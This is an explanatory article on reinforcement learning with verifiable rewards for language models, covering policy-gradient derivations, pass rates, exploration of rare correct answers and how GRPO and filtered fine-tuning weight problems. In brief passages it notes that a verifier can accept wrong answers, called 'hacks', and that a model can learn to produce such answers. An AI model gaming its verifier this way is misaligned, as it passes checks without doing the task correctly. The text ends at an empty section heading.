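# Reinforcement learning against a verifier as a generate-verify-update loop, and what it guarantees for exploration

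## Policies, verifiers and rare correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and an update to the model's parameters makes the right ones more likely. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Developers use this generate-verify-update loop mostly for mathematics and programming, where checking takes little compute and needs no human judge.

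The loop learns from the model's own attempts, so it may not make a correct answer more common if the model almost never gives it. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of some theorem once in a million attempts. A proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, would accept that proof, and the update would favour it. But a developer who samples the model a hundred times will almost certainly never see the proof, so training cannot reward it.

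### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and −10, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0000045. The last token is very unlikely, but its probability would stay above zero even if its logit were −50, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

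The model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes fresh logits for the next position. This makes it autoregressive: each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. The distribution $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. In reinforcement learning generally, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is a complete piece of text. The base model is the policy as it stands before the reinforcement learning in question starts. It may come straight from pretraining on ordinary text, or it may already have gone through other kinds of training.

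Suppose a proof has twenty points at which the model must choose between a good continuation and a bad one, and it picks the good one half the time. The chance of getting all twenty right is $0.5^{20}$, or roughly one in a million. If the chance at each point rises to 0.9, the proof appears in about 12% of attempts. A once-in-a-million proof may therefore be only a moderate change away at each step, but this calculation doesn't show whether training would produce that change.

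### Verifiers, rollouts and pass rates

A verifier is a procedure that scores an output, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. It can compare the model's final number with an answer key or run a program against test cases. Kyars's *What is RLVR?* also counts formal validation, which a proof checker performs, as a source of reward. Acceptance doesn't always match correctness. For example, a model that guesses the right number after a nonsensical derivation passes an answer-key check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts a "hack".

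One complete output sampled from the policy during training is a rollout. The pass rate $p$ is the probability that a single sampled output for a given prompt passes the verifier. If $R(x,y)$ is the verifier's score, then

$$p = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

Because the sum runs over every possible output, a correct answer can be common even though any particular long text is very improbable. A solution of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-46}$, yet the model may solve the problem almost every time because a vast number of differently worded solutions all pass. The proof that turns up once in a million attempts is rare in the stronger sense that all the acceptable proofs, in every wording, have a total probability of $10^{-6}$.

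The pass rate $p$ also depends on how one samples. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) defines it only after fixing the prompt format, the decoding strategy and any hard constraints on the output. Changing the sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the softmax, changes $p$ even if the parameters stay the same.

With several attempts, the relevant quantity is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples passes. All $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

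$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a pass rate of 10% has a pass@5 of about 41%. In an experiment nobody knows $p$ exactly, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns against simply putting the observed pass rate into the formula, because the result is too low on average. The remedy is to draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ that pass, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ of them would contain only failures:

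$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in ten samples, this gives a pass@5 of 50%, where the naive formula gives 41%.

### From REINFORCE to trillion-parameter models

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the learning rule behind the loop as part of REINFORCE, a family of rules for neural networks with random outputs. After each trial, each rule adjusts the network's weights using only the reward and the output the network produced. Williams proved that the average adjustment never points away from higher expected reward.

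When developers began applying reinforcement learning to chat models, the reward typically came from a second network, a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a function that checks answers, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They acknowledged that others had already trained models this way on mathematics alone. The *Tülu 3* training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. The gains were modest: on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

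*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published two months later by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported a far more dramatic result. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The verifier compared final answers with known ones and ran code against test cases, and the model received a further reward for keeping to a set format. At each training step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

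The scale has grown quickly since then. Lambert and colleagues' largest run, on a 405-billion-parameter model, took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 12,000 GPU-hours. A year later, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a single study of how results improve with computing power. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model over thousands of steps, with 128 rollouts per problem and typically far more than a million successful solutions per run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that training its coding model took more computing power after pretraining than during it.

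### Impossible, unsampled and uncommon

More rollouts can turn up a rare correct answer if the policy gives it a low probability. They don't help if the probability is zero, or if it is positive but too small for anyone to sample the answer in practice.

Softmax never gives exactly zero for a finite logit, so an output is impossible only if something else, such as a length limit, rules it out. DeepSeek at first cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so a solution that needed 40,000 could not appear. When the company doubled the limit after 8,200 steps, accuracy and answer length both jumped. Vocabulary filters can also rule out outputs. Microsoft AI uses top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 97% of the probability and sets the logits of the rest to minus infinity. A proof that needs one of the excluded tokens has probability zero, although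 the same parameters could produce it without the filter.

Without such restrictions, every finite text that the generation rules permit has a positive probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Invisible Leash?*, but they add that many correct answers are so improbable that finite sampling will effectively never find them. The table gives the chance of at least one success for different pass rates and numbers of attempts.

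| Pass rate | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 8,192 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 0.013% | 0.8% | 63% |
| One in a hundred | 15% | 72% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A training run will soon sample a correct answer that has a pass rate of one in a hundred. If the pass rate is one in a million, a run that takes 16 or 128 samples per problem will almost always get only zeros from the verifier, just as it would if the policy could never produce the answer.

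Developers may also filter out such problems. Microsoft AI first draws 16 answers and keeps the problem only if between 5% and 80% of them pass. It then draws the full 128 and applies a second filter, which keeps problems with pass rates from 10% to 80%. The once-in-a-million theorem would get past the first filter about once in 60,000 tries. Even then, the proof would almost certainly be discarded, because the second filter requires at least 13 successes out of 128. This sensibly saves computing power, since groups of nearly identical scores teach the model little. But the model learns nothing directly from the hardest problems until something else raises their pass rates.

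The same limit applies to measurement. A model's practical reach, which Wu and colleagues call "empirical support", is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of samples. They allow 4,096 or 8,192 samples per problem for most of their mathematics comparisons. A problem with a pass rate far below one over the number of samples will rarely count as solved, so failure is weak evidence that the model cannot solve it. If all 8,192 attempts fail, the pass rate is below about 0.04% with 95% confidence, but it could still be one in a million. Researchers disagree about whether training enlarges practical reach or mainly makes the model more reliable on problems already within it, and any answer has to specify the number of samples.

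### Exploration

Exploration means obtaining information about outputs the policy seldom produces. Exploitation means using existing information, by shifting probability toward outputs that have passed before. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates in 30% of its attempts, and in one attempt out of 100,000 it tries a reflection argument that would also work. Raising the rate of the coordinate solution to 90% is exploitation. The model could do this without exploration, which here would mean finding out that the reflection argument works.

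A policy can be very random and still explore almost nothing. If a model can choose freely between "so" and "hence" at twenty places in an argument, it can produce over a million different texts that all make the same argument. If that argument is wrong, the verifier rejects every one. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in some trained models by measuring entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread over many options and low when it is concentrated on a few. Training raised the average entropy of these models' individual tokens but lowered the entropy of their final answers.

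Still, the basic loop can search only through randomness. Williams made the same point about REINFORCE, which searches through random variation in the network's outputs, and mentioned systematic search as an alternative in some cases. Plain RLVR samples its rollouts from the policy it is training, so it tests each output as often as the current policy produces it. It therefore gathers the least evidence about the answers that the policy gives the lowest probability.

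Random search of this sort can also end too early. Williams discussed a simple learner with two actions that moves toward the better one on average, but still has a positive probability of settling permanently on the worse one. He compared it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, where the drift favours one barrier but an unlucky run of steps can end the walk at the other. Once the learner stops trying the better action, it gets no more rewards from that action, so it can't learn to return to it.

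## How the generate-verify-update loop becomes a policy gradient

Many training methods generate outputs, verify them and update the model, but people call only some of them reinforcement learning. For example, a developer can discard the wrong answers and fine-tune on the rest, or have the model criticise its own drafts and train it on the revisions. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) covers all of these methods with one definition, the Generator-Verifier-Updater (GVU) operator. A policy gradient follows from this operator in a few lines of calculus. Chojecki also proved a theorem in the other direction, that any smooth update rule is the policy gradient of some verifier. This theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it establishes less than it seems to.

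### Chojecki's operator

The operator takes the model's parameters $\theta$ and returns new ones. The generator draws $N$ prompts and samples an output for each from the current policy. The verifier assigns each prompt and output a number $V(x_i, y_i)$, then converts these numbers into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta V(x_i, y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta V(x_j, y_j)}}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour high values of $V$. At $\beta = 0$ every output counts equally. The updater then refits the model to the weighted batch by choosing the parameters $\theta'$ that minimise

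$$\sum_i w_i \left[-\log \pi_{\theta'}(y_i \mid x_i)\right] + \lambda\, D(\theta', \theta).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for training a model to imitate text, with some examples weighted more than others. The second is an optional penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the old parameters.

Suppose a batch has 16 outputs, of which the verifier accepts one ($V = 1$) and rejects 15 ($V = 0$). With $\beta = 1$, the accepted output gets a weight of 0.15 and each rejected one gets 0.056, so the refit mostly imitates rejected outputs. With $\beta = 5$, the accepted output gets a weight of 0.91. As $\beta$ grows further, this weight approaches 1, and the operator becomes filtered fine-tuning, in which the model imitates only accepted outputs. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a related method that uses the reward itself as the weight, so outputs with zero reward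 drop out. Under Chojecki's exponential rule, a rejected output always keeps some weight, which is a problem when a whole batch fails.

$V$ doesn't have to be accurate. It could come from a proof checker, but also from a learned reward model or the model's assessment of its own work. Chojecki therefore keeps $V$ separate from the model's score on an external set of tests, which is what the training should ultimately improve.

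### Deriving the policy gradient

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the policy gradient for language models in a few steps. For a single prompt, the quantity to increase is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y),$$

which is just the pass rate $p$ if the verifier returns 1 or 0. Changing $\theta$ changes the probabilities of the outputs but not the verifier's verdict on any of them, so the gradient is

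$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible text. Sampling would give an estimate if each term contained the factor $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, since an average over samples counts each output in proportion to its probability. The chain rule supplies the missing factor. The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, which rearranges to $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this gives

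$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\, s_\theta(x,y)\right],$$

where $s_\theta(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the score function. Despite the name, the score function has nothing to do with the verifier's score. It is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest.

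A developer can estimate the gradient by sampling $N$ outputs, multiplying each one's score function by its reward, and averaging the results. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true gradient on average. It doesn't require the verifier's gradient, so the verifier can be any program, such as a compiler or a proof checker.

The probability of a whole output is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

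$$s_\theta(x,y) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The same reward multiplies every term. If an accepted proof contains a false start, the update favours the false start's tokens as much as the decisive step's. Only averaging over many rollouts can separate the two, because false starts also appear in failed outputs.

For a single softmax with one adjustable logit per token, the score function is $1 - \pi_i$ for the sampled token $i$ and $-\pi_j$ for every other token $j$. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0000045, and the model samples the second one and the verifier accepts it. The update then raises the second logit in proportion to 0.73, lowers the first in proportion to 0.73, and lowers the third in proportion to 0.0000045.

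The last step is the baseline. Because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, the average score function is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_\theta] = \sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a number $b$ from the reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled output:

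$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\, s_\theta\right].$$

The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. Without a baseline, a rejected output contributes nothing to the update because its reward is zero. If the pass rate is 30% and $b = 0.3$, an accepted output gets an advantage of 0.7 and a rejected one gets −0.3, so the update also pushes probability away from rejected outputs. The average update is the same with or without the baseline, but a good baseline makes individual batches less noisy.

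In practice the pass rate is unknown, so developers estimate the baseline from the group's rewards. The leave-one-out method compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the rest of its group, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. A plain group mean also includes the rollout's own reward. With $N$ rollouts per group, this multiplies the average update by $1 - 1/N$, which shortens it by about 6% when $N = 16$ but doesn't change its direction.

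In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) point out that this is close to supervised learning. The gradient for imitating an example $y$ is also $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. With rewards of 0 and 1, the main difference is that the model being trained writes the examples.

### When the refit is a policy-gradient step

Chojecki's updater refits the model completely, whereas a policy-gradient method takes one step and then samples again. To connect them, take a single gradient step on the weighted log-likelihood, starting at the current parameters. A penalty that is smallest at the old parameters has no effect on this first step, so its direction is $\sum_i w_i s_i$. For small $\beta$, the weights are approximately $\frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \beta(V_i - \bar V)\right]$, where $\bar V$ is the batch average, and the step becomes

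$$\sum_i w_i s_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i (V_i - \bar V)\, s_i.$$

The first sum is zero on average, and the second averages to $\beta(1 - 1/N)$ times the gradient of expected $V$, with the batch mean serving as the baseline. The operator is therefore a policy gradient, and if $V$ is the verifier's verdict, it performs gradient ascent on the pass rate.

This requires on-policy samples, meaning samples from the model in its current state, because the derivation averages over $\pi_\theta$. If the samples come from an older version of the model, the developer has to multiply each term by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) does this so that it can take several steps on each batch, and it limits the ratio to prevent very large updates. Loops that keep an archive of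 old solutions, or find new ones by search, are much further from being on-policy.

The verifier must also return a single number, because a written critique can't multiply a score function until something converts it to a number. Finally, the update must be a gradient step on the model's weights. Reinforcement learning, in the form RLVR uses, is the special case of the loop that meets all three requirements.

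Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, defines the loop more loosely, allowing the updater to edit a prompt or change the model's architecture. One heading reads "Everything is reinforcement learning", but the derivation doesn't support such a broad claim. Chojecki counts the contents of the context window among the parameters, but rewriting a prompt is a discrete change and has no gradient. One can define such updates as reinforcement learning, but results about policy gradients won't automatically apply to them.

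### A verifier for every update

Chojecki's representation theorem runs from updates back to verifiers. Let $v(\theta)$ be any smooth rule that assigns a direction of movement to each setting of the parameters. The theorem uses the Fisher information matrix,

$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta s_\theta^\top\right],$$

which measures how much the output distribution responds to a small change of the parameters in each direction. If $G$ is invertible, there is a function $V_\theta(x,y)$ for which

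$$v(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_\theta(x,y)\, s_\theta(x,y)\right].$$

The proof simply constructs this function. Let $V_\theta = (G^{-1}v) \cdot s_\theta$, the dot product of the vector $G^{-1}v$ with the score function. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[V_\theta s_\theta] = \mathbb{E}[s_\theta s_\theta^\top]\, G^{-1} v = G\, G^{-1} v = v.$$

Chojecki concludes that any rational update based on the model's own samples implicitly contains a verifier. But the proof constructs $V$ from $v$ without reference to correctness, so it also applies to updates that make the model worse.

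A model with only two possible outputs, one right and one wrong, shows the problem. Let its single parameter $\theta$ be the logit of the right output relative to the wrong one, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score function is $1 - p$ for the right output and $-p$ for the wrong one, and the Fisher matrix is the single number $p(1-p)$. An update that raises $\theta$ at a constant rate of 1 corresponds to

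$$V(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{p}, \qquad V(\text{wrong}) = -\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

An update that lowers $\theta$ at the same rate corresponds to the same values with the signs reversed. The theorem therefore gives a "verifier" for that update too, one that rewards wrong answers. The theorem guarantees only that some set of weights on outputs would reproduce the update on average, and calculating those weights requires already knowing the update.

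These weights can be extreme. In the two-output model, if $p$ is one in a million, the constant upward push corresponds to a weight of a million on the right answer. A system that reproduced the push by sampling would always move in the right direction, but nearly all its steps would be about a million times too small, and about one in a million would be a million times too large.

The average update does not uniquely determine $V$, although Chojecki also describes $V$ as the unique function that reproduces the update. Adding any constant to $V$ leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason that a baseline does. So does adding any function that is uncorrelated with every component of the score function. For example, a 0/1 proof checker and the same checker minus the pass rate are different functions that produce the same average update.

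The invertibility condition is a separate weakness, because it fails even for a softmax with one logit per token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the Fisher matrix $\mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$ maps the all-ones vector to zero and has no inverse. Larger networks have similar redundancies. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) gives the example of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, which makes a closely related matrix non-invertible at every parameter setting. A standard attention layer has the same kind of symmetry between its query weights and its key weights.

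The theorem needs little change when some parameter directions are exactly redundant. If the Fisher matrix maps a direction to zero, a small step in that direction leaves all output probabilities unchanged to first order. One can therefore drop that part of $v$, use a generalised inverse for the rest, and still reproduce the update's first-order effect on the policy.

Near-redundancies, which are directions in parameter space that barely change the output distribution, pose more of a problem. In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Karakida, Akaho and Amari showed that in wide networks with random weights, most eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix are close to zero while the largest is huge. They found a similar pattern in networks with a softmax output in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019). An update of length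 1 along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ needs a $V$ with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 10,000 if the eigenvalue is $10^{-8}$. Trained language models may have different spectra from random networks, but a developer wouldn't recognise a function as a check if its value changed by thousands from one output to the next.

### Constant verifiers and failed batches

In the theorem's setting, if $V$ gives every output the same value $c$, the expected update is $c\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta] = 0$. Chojecki infers that the loop can improve systematically only if the verifier distinguishes between outputs. The expected update is also zero if the verifier assigns rewards at random, independently of the output, so any gains from random rewards must come from something other than the expected value of this plain update.

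The parameters can change even when the average gradient is zero. If every output gets a reward of 1 and there is no baseline, each batch makes its own samples a little more likely. These updates cancel only over many batches, and the parameters change randomly in the meantime. In this case, a leave-one-out baseline makes every advantage exactly zero, so the parameters don't change.

Although a proof checker's output varies across all possible texts, it is constant on a batch that contains no valid proof. Plain REINFORCE then multiplies every score function by zero and leaves the model unchanged. If $V = 0$ for all 16 outputs, Chojecki's operator still gives each a weight of 1/16, whatever the value of $\beta$, and the updater refits the model to its own failures. If the model is flexible enough to fit the batch perfectly and there is no penalty for moving, a complete refit would put all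 the probability for that prompt on those 16 failures. The probability of a valid proof that used to appear once in a million attempts would fall to zero.

A single small step does far less harm, but it does lean slightly the wrong way. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, calculated the average score function given that an output has failed, which is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_\theta \mid \text{rejected}] = -\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p}.$$

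The average pull over all outputs is zero, so if accepted outputs pull towards a higher pass rate, rejected ones must pull away from it. With a pass rate of one in a million, the average pull of a rejected output is about a millionth as strong as that of an accepted one, and random variation between batches would normally be much larger. Developers can easily avoid the problem by skipping the update when there are no correct answers, as the algorithm does in the filtered fine-tuning that Davis and Recht analyse.

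### The Variance Inequality

Even if an update points in the right direction on average, a noisy step can overshoot and make the model worse. Chojecki's Variance Inequality gives a condition under which the expected result of one step is still an improvement. Let $F$ be the external test score and $g^*$ its gradient. Chojecki writes the actual update as

$$\hat g = \rho\, g^* + \xi_G + \xi_V + b,$$

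where $\rho$ measures how closely the average update follows the true gradient, $\xi_G$ is noise from sampling outputs, $\xi_V$ is noise from the verifier's errors, and $b$ is a systematic error in direction.

A step of size $\eta$ gains about $\eta\rho\|g^*\|^2$ on average, because it moves uphill. It can also lose up to $\frac{1}{2}\eta^2 L\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2$, where $L$ is a bound on the curvature of $F$. The gain is larger if

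$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_G} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_V}\right).$$

Each signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the variance of the corresponding noise. A small enough step satisfies the inequality if $\rho$ is positive and the noise is finite.

The proof assumes that $F$ is smooth, the step is small, both kinds of noise average to zero and are uncorrelated, and $b$ is negligible. The assumption about $b$ excludes some of the worst failures. If a verifier consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, its errors don't average out, and the model can learn to produce that answer. Chojecki's inequality is therefore much more useful for verifiers with random errors than for exploitable ones. It leads to a sensible remedy for random errors, which is to average $M$ judges. If the judges' errors are independent,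 this divides the verification noise by $M$.

Chojecki's advice to developers whose training has stalled is to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator". This is no help with a rare proof and a flawless proof checker. The verifier has no noise left to remove, so $\mathrm{SNR}_V$ is infinite and all the trouble comes from sampling. With an unbiased gradient estimate, $\rho = 1$ and the inequality reduces to

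$$\eta L\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_G}\right) < 2.$$

### Rare successes and noisy gradients

For plain REINFORCE without a baseline, one can calculate how the signal-to-noise ratio depends on the pass rate. Let $m$ be the average score function of accepted outputs. Rejected outputs contribute nothing, so the true gradient is $\nabla_\theta p = p\,m$. The average squared length of a one-sample estimate is at least $p\|m\|^2$, and subtracting the squared length of its mean leaves a variance of at least $p(1-p)\|m\|^2$. Averaging over $N$ samples divides the variance by $N$, which gives

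$$\mathrm{SNR}_G \le \frac{p^2\|m\|^2}{p(1-p)\|m\|^2/N} = \frac{Np}{1-p}.$$

For small $p$ this is about $Np$. The table below shows the most favourable case, in which all accepted outputs have the same score function. Real solutions vary, which lowers the ratio and makes the requirements stricter.

| Pass rate | Samples needed if $\eta L = 1$ | Limit on $\eta L$ with 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 1.7 |
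| 1% | 100 | 0.28 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.000032 |

With the step size and curvature bound fixed, satisfying the inequality therefore takes on the order of $1/p$ samples. On average, $1/p$ samples contain one success.

A baseline changes this only slightly. For the leave-one-out estimator, Zhang and colleagues proved that the ratio is below $4Np(1-p)$ if there are at least three samples and the pass rate is under 25% or over 75%. When $p$ is small, the more exact expression in their proof is again about $Np$. Since September 2025 the preprint has carried a notice that an unspecified issue in it is under investigation. However, the proof of this bound uses only the law of total variance and binomial moments, and the algebra is correct.

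Low pass rates are common in real training data. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 problems from a mathematics training set. A 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all 50 attempts on about 34% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so on 25.8%.

Still, the inequality is a sufficient condition, and training can improve a model without satisfying it. In the two-output model, suppose that $p$ is one in a million and the developer takes one sample per step with $\eta = 1$. Using the maximum curvature of $p$ over all values of $\theta$, the inequality would allow a step size of only about 0.00002. But no step can lower $p$ here, because a failure changes nothing and a success raises $p$ to about 2.7 in a million. The bound is much stricter than necessary because the curvature is greatest when $p$ is around 0.2, while the curve is almost flat where successes are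 rare.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved something similar in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* for a learner that chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of actions, each with its own logit. The standard analysis assumes constant bounds on noise and curvature, so it requires the step size to shrink over time. They showed that both quantities shrink as the gradient does, which means a small constant step size is enough for the learner to converge to the best action with probability one, even with a single sample per step. Each action's probability falls no faster than in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, so the learner keeps trying all of them and avoids the permanent trap in Williams's two-action example. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to any constant step size.

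These theorems describe the limit of infinite training, and the proof by Mei and colleagues assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. A pass/fail verifier breaks that assumption because it gives every valid proof the same reward. The theorems also may not carry over to language models, which share parameters between outputs. Even where the theorems apply, convergence can be extremely slow if the best action starts out rare.

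Even when the expected improvement is positive, the model may take a long time to find the rare answer. In the two-output example, the expected gain in $p$ is about 1.7 trillionths per step, all of it from the one step in a million that samples the right answer. A developer could take 16 samples per step and satisfy the inequality by making the step size very small, but about 99.998% of the batches would contain no success and leave the parameters unchanged. The first success would take 62,500 batches on average, regardless of the step size.

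## How different update rules weight rare successes

When a rollout on a hard problem passes, the advantage determines how much the update raises its probability. Plain REINFORCE uses the reward itself as the advantage, so a success has a weight of 1 however hard the problem is. Other methods divide by the spread of the group's rewards, or average over only the accepted rollouts. Davis and Recht showed that, with rewards of 0 and 1, these choices also change what the training maximises, although developers usually justify them as ways to reduce noise.

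### A function of the pass rate

Their result covers any method in which a rollout's weight depends only on its own verdict and on how many other rollouts in its group passed. Suppose that $s$ of the others passed, and that the method then gives a weight of $b_s$ to an accepted rollout and $a_s$ to a rejected one. The constant $a_s$ acts as a baseline and drops out of the average, which leaves $(b_s - a_s)\nabla_\theta p$. The distribution of $s$ depends only on $p$, so averaging over $s$ gives some function of $p$ times $\nabla_\theta p$. On average, every such method therefore performs gradient ascent on

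$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(p_x)\right], \qquad \nabla_\theta J_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h'(p_x)\, \nabla_\theta p_x\right],$$

where $p_x$ is the pass rate on prompt $x$ and the weighting rule determines $h$. The derivative $h'(p)$ is the weight that the method puts on raising the pass rate of a prompt. For plain REINFORCE, $h(p) = p$ and the weight is always 1.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used for DeepSeek-R1, compares each reward with the mean and standard deviation of its group:

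$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

In a large group, the mean reward is close to the pass rate $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *SPPO* (2026) shows that an accepted rollout then gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a rejected one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At a pass rate of 1%, these are about 9.9 and −0.1. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the average update, but dividing by the standard deviation gives $\nabla_\theta p$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so GRPO approximately maximises $\arcsin\sqrt p$.

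Now suppose a developer samples until some outputs pass, discards the failures, and takes one step to imitate the rest. The average step is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_\theta \mid \text{accepted}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\, s_\theta]}{p} = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} = \nabla_\theta \log p.$$

This form of filtered fine-tuning maximises $\log p$, with a weight of $1/p$.

| Method | $h(p)$ | Weight at $p = 0.5$ | Weight at $p = 0.01$ | Weight at $p = 0.0001$ |
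|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, sampling until success | $\log p$ | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |

The weight multiplies $\nabla_\theta p$, which equals $p$ times the average score function of the accepted outputs and so usually shrinks as successes become rarer. A weight of $1/p$ cancels the factor of $p$ exactly, so the average update on a hard problem can be as large as on an easy one.

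The weight is set per problem, so a correct solution gets no extra weight for being rare. For example, a model might solve a geometry problem with coordinates in 30% of its attempts and with a reflection argument in one attempt out of 100,000. If both solutions appear in the same group, all three methods give them the same advantage, because both pass. Under $\log p$, the weight would be about 3.3 ($1/0.3$), even though the reflection argument is far rarer than that. These methods can therefore shift effort toward problems that the model rarely solves, but they don't favour unusual solutions to problems that it often solves.

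GRPO also gives large weights to problems that the model almost always solves. Its weight is lowest at a pass rate of 50% and rises again to 10 at 99%, where $\log p$ has a weight of about 1. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation and so returns to $h(p) = p$. The division keeps the typical size of the advantages the same at every pass rate, with a mean square of 1. Statisticians use the same arcsine function to stabilise the variance of proportions, but *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) leaves open whether this property makes training more stable.

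Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any other $h$ to $h(p) = p$. If the model is flexible enough, the best policy for every increasing $h$ is one that always answers correctly. On a single prompt, changing $h$ only changes the step size. But a real model shares its parameters among thousands of prompts and trains for a limited time, so the weight $h$ gives each prompt affects which problems the model learns first, and may affect whether it ever learns the others.

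### Filtered fine-tuning and expectation-maximization

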